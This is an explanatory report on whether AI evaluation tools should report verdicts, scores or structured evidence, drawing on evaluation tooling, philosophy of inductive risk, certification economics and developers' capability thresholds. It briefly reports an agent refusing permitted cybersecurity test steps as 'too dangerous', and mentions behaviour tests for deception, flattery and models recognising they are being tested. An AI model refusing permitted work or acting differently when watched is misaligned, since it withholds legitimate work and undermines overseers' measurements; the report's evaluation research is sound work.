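# Should AI Evaluation Tools Report Verdicts, Scores or Structured Evidence?

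## What an AI evaluation produces and who acts on it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions that the evaluator sets. The evaluator, who may be a person or an organisation, gives the system tasks, records what it does, marks the results and reports them to someone who has a decision to make. Developers evaluate their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and nonprofits such as METR also run evaluations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators a common guide based on the network's work. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the network.

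An evaluator can report the result in three forms. A verdict assigns it to a category that implies a decision, such as "safe" or "threshold not reached". A score gives it as a number on a scale, such as a success rate, a rating or a rank. Structured evidence states explicit claims and links each one to the findings, methods, assumptions and doubts that bear on it. The form determines how much of the judging the evaluator does and how much they leave to the decision-maker, the person who acts on the report.

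### From task to report

An evaluation starts with a claim that somebody wants to check. The network's guide asks evaluators to decide on their purpose first and then define exactly what they want to measure. "Good at science" is too vague to test, so an evaluator might instead measure the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the clearest vocabulary for the rest. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and a rule for success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies between runs. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate step. The outcome is how things stand when the trial ends. This can differ from what the transcript suggests. For example, an agent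 (a model that works through many steps with tools) may end a trial with a message that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the surrounding software that lets it run a program or try again after an error, and it includes the prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. Anthropic uses a separate term, "evaluation harness", for the system that assigns the tasks and totals the scores. Any test of an agent tests the model and harness together, so a different harness or a bigger budget can change the result.

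Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give on a test, for example by rewording the instructions or letting the model reason for longer. With too little elicitation, the test understates the model's ability. But if an evaluator keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions that supply the final result, that result can overstate it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and a final 20–30% that remain unseen until the final run.

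A scorer, which can be a rule, a person or another AI model, then marks the answers. A rule, such as a check that a program passes its tests, is cheap and repeatable, but it rejects good answers in an unexpected form. Human experts give the best judgements on open-ended work, but they are slow and expensive. AI models can mark open-ended answers at scale, though their marks vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises evaluators to calibrate them against human experts.

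Aggregation combines the marks into a result, and the right calculation depends on what the reader needs to know. Suppose an agent solves a task in 75% of independent trials. Its chance of succeeding in all of three trials is 0.75³, or 42%, and its chance of succeeding in at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. The 42% is the relevant figure for a company that wants a dependable customer-service agent, while the 98% is relevant to someone worried about an attacker who can try again.

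None of these totals shows why an agent failed, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a test of 40 cybersecurity challenges, each run ten times, in which performance was unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found the agent declining key steps, often as "too dangerous", or giving up halfway. Some of the apparent inability was therefore probably unwillingness. A keyword search caught only a few of these cases because models word their refusals in many ways. The team then had another AI model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and its labels were 99% accurate on a sample that a researcher had labelled by hand.

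### What the tools report by default

UK AISI publishes an open-source framework called Inspect, which other evaluators also use. UK AISI's *Inspect* describes an evaluation as having a dataset of prompts with target answers, one or more solvers that get a response from the model, and a scorer. A finished run typically produces an accuracy figure and its standard error, which indicates how much the accuracy might change with a different sample of tasks. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* adds that several displays reduce the run to one headline number. Confidence intervals are available only if the evaluator requests them.

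Inspect's log contains much more than the headline score. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it records each sample's input, output, target and score, along with the run's settings. If a reviewer later corrects a score, Inspect keeps the old value and can record who changed it and why. By default, then, Inspect reports a score and stores the raw material for structured evidence in a log that readers of that score may never open.

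That headline also depends on counting rules. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a wrong answer earns zero and so does a detected refusal, and both stay in the denominator. A sample drops out of the calculation if the scoring crashes or if the grading model returns something unreadable. Take four samples: one right, one wrong, one crash, one unreadable grade. Inspect reports 50% accuracy, on the strength of two samples. The rules are reasonable, but nobody could guess them from the 50%. (UK AISI also calls the mark on each single sample a "verdict". Those marks add up to a score, which becomes a verdict in the wider sense only when somebody ties it to a decision.)

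Petri comes closer to structured evidence. It tests conduct, such as deception or flattery, whereas most Inspect tasks test skill. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company later handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that outsiders would see the results as neutral. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model generates a scenario from a short seed text and talks to the target model. A judge model then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions.

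Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that Petri gives a written reason for every mark above 1 and cites numbered messages in the transcript, so a reader who doubts a mark can check the messages behind it. It advises users to start with the marks that concern the audit itself, such as whether the target recognised that it was being tested. It also advises them to rely more on differences between runs than on absolute numbers, because judge models are not perfectly calibrated.

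Other tools report a verdict. Letta, a company that makes software for AI agents, gives a sample printout in *Understanding results* for a run of three tasks. It shows an average score of 0.83, two passes out of three, and a statement that the run passed its quality gate of 0.75. A quiet mode shows only a tick and the word "passed", so a reader can't tell that the result comes from a tiny sample.

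### Hard cases

Many results mix the forms. A letter grade such as a B works as a coarse score when no rule ties it to a decision, even though it is a category, as a verdict is. If a buyer's policy accepts nothing below a B, the same grade becomes a verdict. A score printed in colour, such as 34% in green, includes a verdict because somebody had to decide where green ends. A percentage beside a cut-off ("34%, cut-off 40%") leaves the comparison to the reader, but every reader will make it, so in practice this is a verdict shown with the score and cut-off behind it.

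OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a long document on the model's tests, limits and safeguards, contains a real hard case. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines the section on persuasion. Its heading gave a "Persuasion Score" of "Medium", which is a category, despite being called a score. Under thresholds that OpenAI had set in advance, the model's voice mode was low risk, and its text mode only "marginally" crossed from low to medium. Samadi worries that people will repeat the label more readily than the qualification. That seems right, because someone who repeats "GPT-4o is medium risk for persuasion" is quoting the document accurately but leaving out most of the finding.

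A long report that ends "we judge the risk low" gives a verdict. The pages before it are structured evidence if a reader can trace the verdict to particular findings and see which doubts the writers weighed. Otherwise they are background reading. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is one particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim and may also rest on interviews or a review of documents. By that distinction, "we judge the risk low" is the conclusion of an assessment. Safety cases, which argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, are the most formal version of such reports.

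### One result in three forms

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks, in which it must work out why an experiment failed. The developer's policy sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards, at 40 tasks solved. The model solves 34.

With 100 tasks, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

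0.34 ± 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 100) ≈ 0.34 ± 0.09,

or about 25% to 43%. The threshold lies inside that range. And the interval allows only for the luck of drawing these hundred tasks and not another hundred like them.

The transcripts show that 12 of the 66 failures were refusals, so the model solved 34 of the 88 tasks it attempted (39%). If it had attempted the other 12 and solved half of them, it would have solved 40 of the 100. Success was also still rising at the largest budget setting the evaluator tried. When that happens, OpenAI advises describing the score as performance under that harness and budget, and presenting it as a lower bound.

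As a verdict, the result reads:

> Capability threshold not reached.

As a score:

> 34%.

As structured evidence:

> **Claim 1.** With refusals counted as failures, the model solved 34 of 100 tasks, fewer than the threshold of 40. The approximate 95% interval is 25% to 43%, so the true rate could be above the threshold. **Claim 2.** The score may understate the model's ability. The model refused 12 tasks and solved 34 of the 88 it attempted (39%). **Claim 3.** The model's success rate was still rising at the largest budget we tried, so we have not found its maximum. **Assumption.** The tasks resemble the problems that a person misusing the model would face. We did not test this.

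The verdict is correct, but it would be the same if the model had solved nothing. It leaves out how far the model was from the threshold, the reasons to think the true gap is smaller, and who set the threshold at 40 and why.

The bare score leaves out different information. It comes without a threshold, and without a baseline, such as the success rate of trained laboratory staff, a reader cannot tell whether 34% is alarming or unimpressive. Adding the interval would show the uncertainty due to chance, but the reader would still not know about the refusals or the budget.

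Structured evidence hides less about the test, but the three claims here don't settle whether a model that solves 39% of the tasks it attempts, with success still climbing, is close enough to 40% to need the stronger safeguards. A hurried reader may also stop after the first claim. And because the evaluator chose which claims to include, readers couldn't tell from the text if the team had run a fourth check and left it out.

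### Readers and decisions

Many kinds of people read evaluation reports. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users. Samadi adds regulators, journalists, civil-society groups and the developer's own safety committees. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) suggests that evaluators' habits, which shape their choice of tests, may not match what decision-makers need to know. In the invented case, the readers' needs differ a good deal.

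| Reader | Decision | What this reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's leadership | Release the model, restrict it or hold it back | How likely a stronger test is to reach 40, and how much harm a wrong release could do |
| Safeguards team | Which protections to add or keep | What caused the 12 refusals, and whether a determined user could get round them |
| Buyer | Whether to purchase, and for which work | Whether the tasks resemble the buyer's own, how the model performs with its safeguards on, and the cost per solved task |
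| Regulator | Whether the developer has met its duties, and whether to step in | Who ran the test, on which version of the system, and whether another evaluator could check the logs |
| Public and press | Whether to trust the model and its developer | What the test covered, what it left out, and who made the final judgement |

Regulators and the public face an extra difficulty because they usually care about harm in the world, which the tests don't measure directly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reminds policymakers that safety tests measure proxies. For example, a test may show that a model can supply certain information without showing whether people could find the same information through a web search.

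How to count the 12 refusals depends on which reader in the table is using the result. For a laboratory thinking of buying the model, a refusal is a failure like any other, so 34% is the right figure. The safeguards team wants to know what the model could do for somebody who had broken its protections. For that purpose the refused tasks are missing data, and 39% is the better guide, though with only 88 tasks its interval runs from about 28% to 49%. Even that figure may be the wrong one to watch, because a low success rate can still matter in practice when the attacker can afford repeated attempts, as OpenAI points out. The safeguards team would therefore also want to know what each solved task cost.

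## What a verdict adds to the evidence, and when a simple answer helps

In the troubleshooting example, the verdict "capability threshold not reached" depends on somebody's decision that stronger safeguards should begin at 40 solved tasks. No transcript could supply that decision. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the people who gather evidence can avoid making such decisions. Economists have asked the related question of why testers who have measured something exactly so often publish only "pass".

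### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that scientists cannot avoid such decisions. ("Qua", in the title of his paper, means "in the role of".) Other writers had already pointed out that scientists choose their topics and bring their own preferences into the laboratory. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found this too weak. A critic could answer that the choice of topic comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist keeps personal preferences out of it. He wanted to show that value judgements belong to the reasoning itself, even when the scientist does everything right. His argument goes like this:

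1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

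The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Rudner supports with two examples from factory inspection. We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of some toxic ingredient, but we need less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Even if samples supported both claims equally well, it could be right to ship the buckles and hold back the drug.

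In statistics, researchers make this decision before running a test, by choosing a significance level, which sets how often the test will raise a false alarm when there is nothing to find. Rudner quotes a textbook of his day that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and attributes them to habit.

The choice of confidence level can decide a verdict. Suppose the evaluator of the troubleshooting tasks will announce "threshold not reached" only if the data rule out a true success rate of 40% or more. The model solved 34 of 100 tasks. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its true success rate is about 42%, so the evaluator can't make the announcement. At 85% confidence, the limit is about 39%, so they can. The transcripts provide no reason to prefer one level to the other. The choice reflects how bad the evaluator thinks it is to miss a danger compared with raising a false alarm, and the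 worse they think it is, the higher the level they will require.

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term that Carl Hempel introduced in 1965.

### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) agreed with most of this but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting hypotheses forces scientists to make value judgements, then accepting hypotheses isn't their job. In his view, they should report how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence, and the people who have to act should decide what to do.

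His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. A sample tests clean, which makes it probable to some degree that the whole batch is free of active virus. How probable this needs to be depends on who will get the injection. A doctor inoculating a child needs more assurance than a vet inoculating a pet monkey, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which of them will use the vaccine. Accepting the hypothesis may lead the doctor to rely on it too readily, while rejecting it deprives the vet of a usable vaccine. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be too strict for those with less at stake. The scientist can give both of them the probability, or make a separate decision for each.

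Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which requires a standard of proof, as accepting any hypothesis does. Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities.

That answer works better for a scientist's private beliefs than for a published report. I can be fairly confident of rain without accepting any claim about how confident I am, but a report has to state a figure, and its writer has to decide that the figure is good enough to print. Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious against his view. He also admitted that books on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He wrote that these difficulties might be fatal to his proposal, but that they could not save the idea that scientists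 accept hypotheses.

### One probability, two decisions

Jeffrey's proposal needs readers who can turn a probability into a decision. The rule he used is to choose the action with the highest expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability. In one of his examples, a skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would dislike a soaking as much as they would enjoy skating. Trying the ice scores 4 − 1 = 3 and staying on the bank scores 0, so the skater should try it.

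When the choice is whether to pay for protection, the same reasoning gives what weather forecasters call the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss that it would prevent, and p the probability that the loss will happen without it. Protecting costs C for certain, while going without costs pL on average. Protection is therefore worth its price when pL > C, which is to say when

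p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the reader's own cut-off. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident without an extra safeguard that costs 2 million. The firm that made the model counts only its own losses from an incident, while a public authority also counts the losses of outsiders.

| | Firm | Public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard (C) | 2 million | 2 million |
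| Loss from an incident (L) | 20 million | 200 million |
| Cut-off (C/L) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss at p = 0.05 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Decision | Go without | Protect |

The firm and the authority agree about the evidence and the price of the safeguard, and neither has made an arithmetic error. But for any probability between 0.01 and 0.10, the firm would judge the risk acceptable and the authority would judge it unacceptable, so no single verdict from the evaluator can serve both.

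The firm and the authority could both decide with only a rough probability. If the evaluator could say only that p lies between 0.02 and 0.08, the firm would still go without protection and the authority would still protect. With a range of 0.005 to 0.15, neither could decide, and both would have a reason to pay for more testing.

The rule assumes that the protection works completely. If a safeguard prevents only half of the loss, both cut-offs double, to 0.20 and 0.02. The rule also treats a loss of 200 million as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 20 million, although the larger loss might bankrupt the firm. Jeffrey made a similar point about bets. For someone of moderate means, an even-odds bet on a likely win is attractive at $1 but reckless at $1,000. To guard against the worst outcomes, some statisticians of his time recommended minimising the greatest possible loss and ignoring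 the averages. Jeffrey thought this far too cautious as a general policy but sensible in some situations, and he admitted that nobody could say which ones.

A more basic problem is that AI evaluators seldom have a p, the probability of harm. The 34% in the troubleshooting example is the share of tasks solved, so putting 0.34 into the rule as p would give a meaningless result. To estimate the probability of harm from that share, someone has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how much they would gain from it, and what other obstacles they would face.

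### Judgements made before the result

Jeffrey's division of labour also assumes that the evidence reaches the reader free of value judgements. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that evidence usually contains such judgements when errors have practical consequences. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin. Three sets of examiners counted tumours on the same slides of the female rats' livers and got different results: the original team, a pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists whom a contractor assembled for the paper industry in 1990. The seven couldn't agree among themselves and settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who classifies every borderline slide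 the same way, as healthy or as cancerous, will tend to make dioxin look safer or more dangerous than it is. The 1990 reading led Maine to relax its regulations.

Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, since any bias would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. Here it could not work fully, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver and an expert could recognize the slides from rats given those doses.

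Douglas finds that scientists face similar choices before and after reading the slides, when they design the study and when they interpret it. Each group had 50 female rats. If a dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain no extra cases about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). A study that finds no extra cancers at a low dose may therefore mean that the dose is safe or that the study was too small. Countries that assumed that a safe dose exists set limits about a hundred times higher than those that did not.

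This gives her an answer to Jeffrey. The figure that reaches the decision-maker already depends on choices of this kind, and the decision-maker can't weigh risks they never hear about. Her claim doesn't apply when an error would harm nobody or when there is almost no chance of one, because the scientist then has nothing to weigh. Values affect how much evidence is enough, but they can't replace evidence, so wanting a hypothesis to be true is never a reason to believe it.

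The 12 refusals in the troubleshooting test are that evaluator's borderline slides, because the score depends on whether they count as failures.

The adviser makes one more choice at the end, when putting the result into the form the reader requires. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, bases a new version of Rudner's argument on this step. Suppose a form offers "low" for risks under 5% and "medium" for anything higher, and the evaluator estimates the risk at between 4% and 6%. The evaluator has to tick one box, and the sensible choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Steele also strengthens Rudner's point about stated probabilities by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions, which is where Jeffrey's answer looked weakest.

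*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives the best defence of value-free reporting. Betz says its critics assume that useful advice must consist of plain claims, such as "dioxins cause cancer". Scientists can instead weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range, repeat the analysis at several significance levels, or state what they have been unable to rule out. They can also put the value judgement in an if-clause, as in "if we accept this error rate, then we find the following". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors similar guidance. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to a variable with a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

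Douglas has objected elsewhere that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so someone still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep hedging until the remaining doubt is no greater than the doubt about whether coal burns. Policymakers rely on facts like that without weighing the consequences of error.

Structured evidence, as this report uses the term, is close to Betz's method. The statement "With refusals counted as failures, the model solved 34 of 100 tasks" is true whether or not refusals should count as failures. But an evaluation with ten two-option choices has 1,024 versions of the score. No evaluator will print them all, and a good evaluator will favour those that could change somebody's decision, which requires judging which mistakes matter. Betz grants that scientists may be unable to find and state every uncertainty, but he regards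 this as a practical obstacle to an ideal still worth pursuing. He also accepts the need to investigate properly whether policymakers would ignore very nuanced advice.

I think Betz is right that an evaluator can avoid the large value judgement in a verdict, and Douglas is right that many smaller ones remain. Structured evidence lets a reader find some of these and disagree with them. Rudner would probably have approved, because he concluded that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make, and that those who make them without noticing have lost control of part of their method.

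### Why more detail should never hurt

A verdict leaves out information, and a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953 states when readers are better off with the full result. One report is finer than another if anyone who has it could produce the other from it by rounding, sorting into categories or adding random noise. A single rational reader who gets the finer report without extra expense or effort never does worse with it, whatever decision they face and whatever they stand to lose, because they can always produce the coarser report themselves and act on that alone. Conversely, if one report is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, it must be finer in this sense.

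A reader who sees only verdicts can lose money, as the example of the firm and the authority shows. Suppose that a third of models have a 0.5% risk of an incident, a third have 5% and a third have 20%. An evaluator fails every model above 10% and publishes only the verdicts. The firm loses nothing, because its own cut-off is 10%. The authority's cut-off is 1%, and the models that pass have an average risk of 2.75%, so it pays 2 million to protect against each of them. If it could see the probabilities, it would not pay for protection against the 0.5% models. It would accept an expected loss of 1 million on each instead, saving an average of 1 million per model.

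### Reasons to publish less

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the report takes no money or effort to produce or read, that it has a single, rational reader, and that the evidence is the same however the evaluator reports it. Each argument for a coarse result applies only when at least one of these assumptions fails.

**Attention.** Every report takes time to read. In the last example, exact probabilities save the authority 1 million on one model in three, or an average of about 330,000 per model, which would pay for a lot of expert reading. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help has much less to gain from a long report, and a tick from a tester they trust may serve them better. In its survey of the economic literature, *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) mentions work suggesting that even rational readers can end up worse off when given too much information, partly because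 they then choose to take in less.

The same paper also reports some evidence against coarse ratings. A US law of 2005 directed the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the exact figures on its appliance energy labels with a star rating, to make the labels easier for consumers. The agency reviewed the research, ran its own tests and found that people learned most from the exact expected energy cost. That cost is a single dollar figure that a shopper can compare with the price tag, so the finding doesn't show that shoppers would cope with a long technical report. It does suggest that a result can be easy to read without being coarse. Giving busy readers a short summary is also no reason to withhold the rest of the evidence from other readers.

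A rational reader in Blackwell's sense wants the same things before and after seeing a result, but people under pressure may not. Once a developer's leaders have spent heavily on a model and a rival is about to launch, they will find it easy to read a score of 34 out of 100 generously, and they might do the same with 43. If they agreed before the test to add safeguards at 40, it is harder for them to justify not doing so. Developers' published capability thresholds depend on this idea of committing in advance.

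Such a rule can't account for things its writers did not foresee, such as the 12 refusals. It may also just move the pressure to an earlier stage, because someone who wants a result of 39 can put less effort into elicitation. Since the rule restricts what the leaders may do, the evaluator can still publish the evidence along with the verdict under the rule.

The evaluator may come under pressure too. *Opacity and honest certification*, a 2013 working paper, models a certifier whom producers can try to bribe. It finds that vaguer disclosure can keep the certifier honest in some conditions, because the vagueness makes honest certification more attractive to the producers of good products. The details depend heavily on who would accept the bribe. For an AI evaluator, the bribe would more likely be continued access to models than cash.

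Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue that how an evaluator reports results can affect what evidence it gets. When certification is voluntary, firms with middling products may not submit them to a tester who would publish their exact marks. A pass gives them the same label as better products, so more of these firms take part.

In their simplest model, sellers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each seller knows their own. A certifier can measure quality perfectly, but applying takes an amount c of the seller's time and trouble. Buyers then estimate quality from what the certifier publishes, and a seller gains when that estimate is higher.

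Under exact grading, a seller of quality x who applies gets an estimate of x. A seller who stays away gets the average quality of everyone who stayed away, which is x/2 if x is the lowest quality to apply. If applying costs c, that lowest seller is just willing to apply when x − c = x/2, so x = 2c. If c is 0.4, only sellers above 0.8 apply, and buyers know only that the rest are below 0.8. A pass mark at 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.75 to sellers who pass and 0.25 to everyone else. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost of 0.4, so the whole top half applies.

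Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honours" scheme, which gives a single pass grade to a middle range of quality and exact marks to the best. They judge each scheme by the average squared gap between true quality and buyers' estimate of it, so a lower figure means better-informed buyers.

| Scheme | Who applies at c = 0.2 | Error | Who applies at c = 0.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marks | Top 60% | 0.005 | Top 20% | 0.043 |
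| Pass or fail | Top 50% | 0.021 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Honours | Top 80% | 0.001 | Top 60% | 0.011 |

Exact marks inform buyers better than a bare pass when applying is cheap, but worse when it is expensive, because they then drive too many sellers away. For this even spread of quality, the two are equally informative when applying costs about 0.31. Honours beats both here, although a plain pass can be the most informative when good products are rare. More generally, the most informative scheme is always either pass-fail or honours, never exact grading.

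Real labels fit this pattern. Of the 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries whose grading the economists could find, only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels, but all 5 mandatory labels did. For example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory label on large American appliances states their energy use.

A more detailed report can also do harm when it has many readers, who may react to one another. Kamenica (2019), reviewing this literature, gives the example of bank solvency, where a planner might leave everyone better off by releasing only partial information. Exact figures could start a run on the weakest bank. In AI, some readers may be attackers, and an exact ranking of models by how much they help with a dangerous task would be useful both to a regulator and to somebody choosing which model to misuse.

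### When a pass mark serves the seller

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume a certifier who wants the public to know as much as possible. A certifier who wants to make money may also publish a simple pass, for worse reasons. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier, who earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain that nearly everyone passes, and that each seller will pay a large fee to avoid looking like one of the few very bad sellers who didn't pass. The certifier can therefore collect a lot of money while telling buyers almost nothing. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

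Something similar happens when sellers choose the test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who don't know the quality of what they sell and can pay to find out. They conclude that simple pass-fail tests are then likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

A test can suit the person who designed it without anyone lying. In the best-known example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases.

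The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately imprecise investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. As a result, 60% of defendants are convicted, and half of those are innocent.

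The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones it cleared, which is again 70. The prosecutor, who designed the test around the judge's cut-off, gets all of the benefit.

A stricter judge is harder to exploit with a convenient test. Robertson extends the example to a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than failing to convict a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction counts for minus 2, a correct decision for plus 1 and a wrongful acquittal for 0, the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 75% likely. This is an instance of Rudner's fourth step, in which a worse error calls for a higher standard of proof. Under this standard, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 0.30/0.75, or 40%, of cases.

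### Which assumptions hold for AI evaluation

The participation argument applies only to some AI evaluations. Anybody can test a model that is on public sale, just as a magazine can buy a camera and review it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen expect detailed grades where testers don't need the maker's cooperation, and public AI leaderboards, which give exact scores and ranks, fit that prediction. An evaluator does need cooperation to test an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. If the test is voluntary, a promise to publish only a coarse result might persuade a reluctant developer to take part. This is a reason to limit only what the public sees, since a regulator could still receive the full results in confidence.

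Their model also assumes that sellers know their own quality. AI developers often have to run the tests to find out what an AI model can do, so they are more like the uninformed sellers that DeMarzo and colleagues study. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite other research showing that, when firms are unsure of their own quality, it can matter whether the public learns about failed attempts at certification. Readers of an AI evaluation therefore have good reason to ask which tests the developer ran but did not report.

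Developers who test their own models are much like the prosecutor. They choose the tasks, the harness and the amount of elicitation, they often know the cut-off in advance, and they have an interest in one answer. They can honestly report the result of a test so crude that it passes many models a better test would catch. Kamenica's review stresses that models like the prosecutor example depend on the assumption that readers understand how the information was produced. The judge knows how crude the investigation is and discounts its findings, but someone who reads only "threshold not reached" can't do that. If the judge took every "guilty" at face value, the prosecutor could report everyone as guilty and win every case. So readers need to know how the test worked as well as its result.

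The motive Lizzeri describes fits some evaluators poorly. UK AISI is a government body and doesn't depend on fees for certificates. But few outside evaluators get early access to the most advanced models, so they face little of the competition that could push them towards full disclosure.

Limited attention constrains buyers and the public much more than a regulator or a safeguards team, whose job includes reading the evidence. A rule fixed in advance makes most sense for a developer's leadership, because they feel the pressure to release most directly.

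In AI, the firm's cut-off is likely to differ widely from the authority's, because many of the losses from a misused model would fall on people who neither made it nor bought it. If the developer applies the cost-loss rule honestly and reports "risk acceptable", an outsider who knows the developer's cut-off was 0.10 learns that the developer estimated the probability at no more than 0.10. Someone whose own cut-off is 0.01 can't decide from that and needs the estimate itself.

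## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

A developer that publishes a capability threshold tells outsiders its cut-off before it has a result to defend. Thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most advanced models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies and lists capability thresholds first among their common elements.

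Under these policies, a model that crosses a capability threshold gets stronger safeguards, but people have to use judgement at almost every step from identifying a danger to applying a safeguard.

### From a danger to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) sets out these steps in detail. This version applied when the company released its model Claude Opus 4.

Every threshold depends on a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, with what result, and which skill they lack that an AI model could supply. Anthropic's staff have to make a compelling case that they have found the most likely and most damaging threats and haven't overlooked any that carries substantial risk. The threshold itself is a sentence describing a capability. The lower of the two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for example, is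 the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached a weapons threshold, because that would mean having someone build a weapon. Evaluators therefore use proxies, such as questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes proxy tests with performance levels that the company sets in advance. A model that reaches one of these levels may have reached the capability threshold.

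Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance too, but stopped in October 2024. It explained that a fixed test can miss a new danger or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Since then it has asked for an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold. The 2025 policy therefore states the threshold but not the score that would count as crossing it.

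A safety margin has to allow for users finding better prompts and building better tools after the test. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. The 2025 policy calls for informal forecasts instead, and requires a full new assessment once effective compute has grown fourfold or six months of better techniques have accumulated. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do and adds "appropriate safety margins", without giving a figure.

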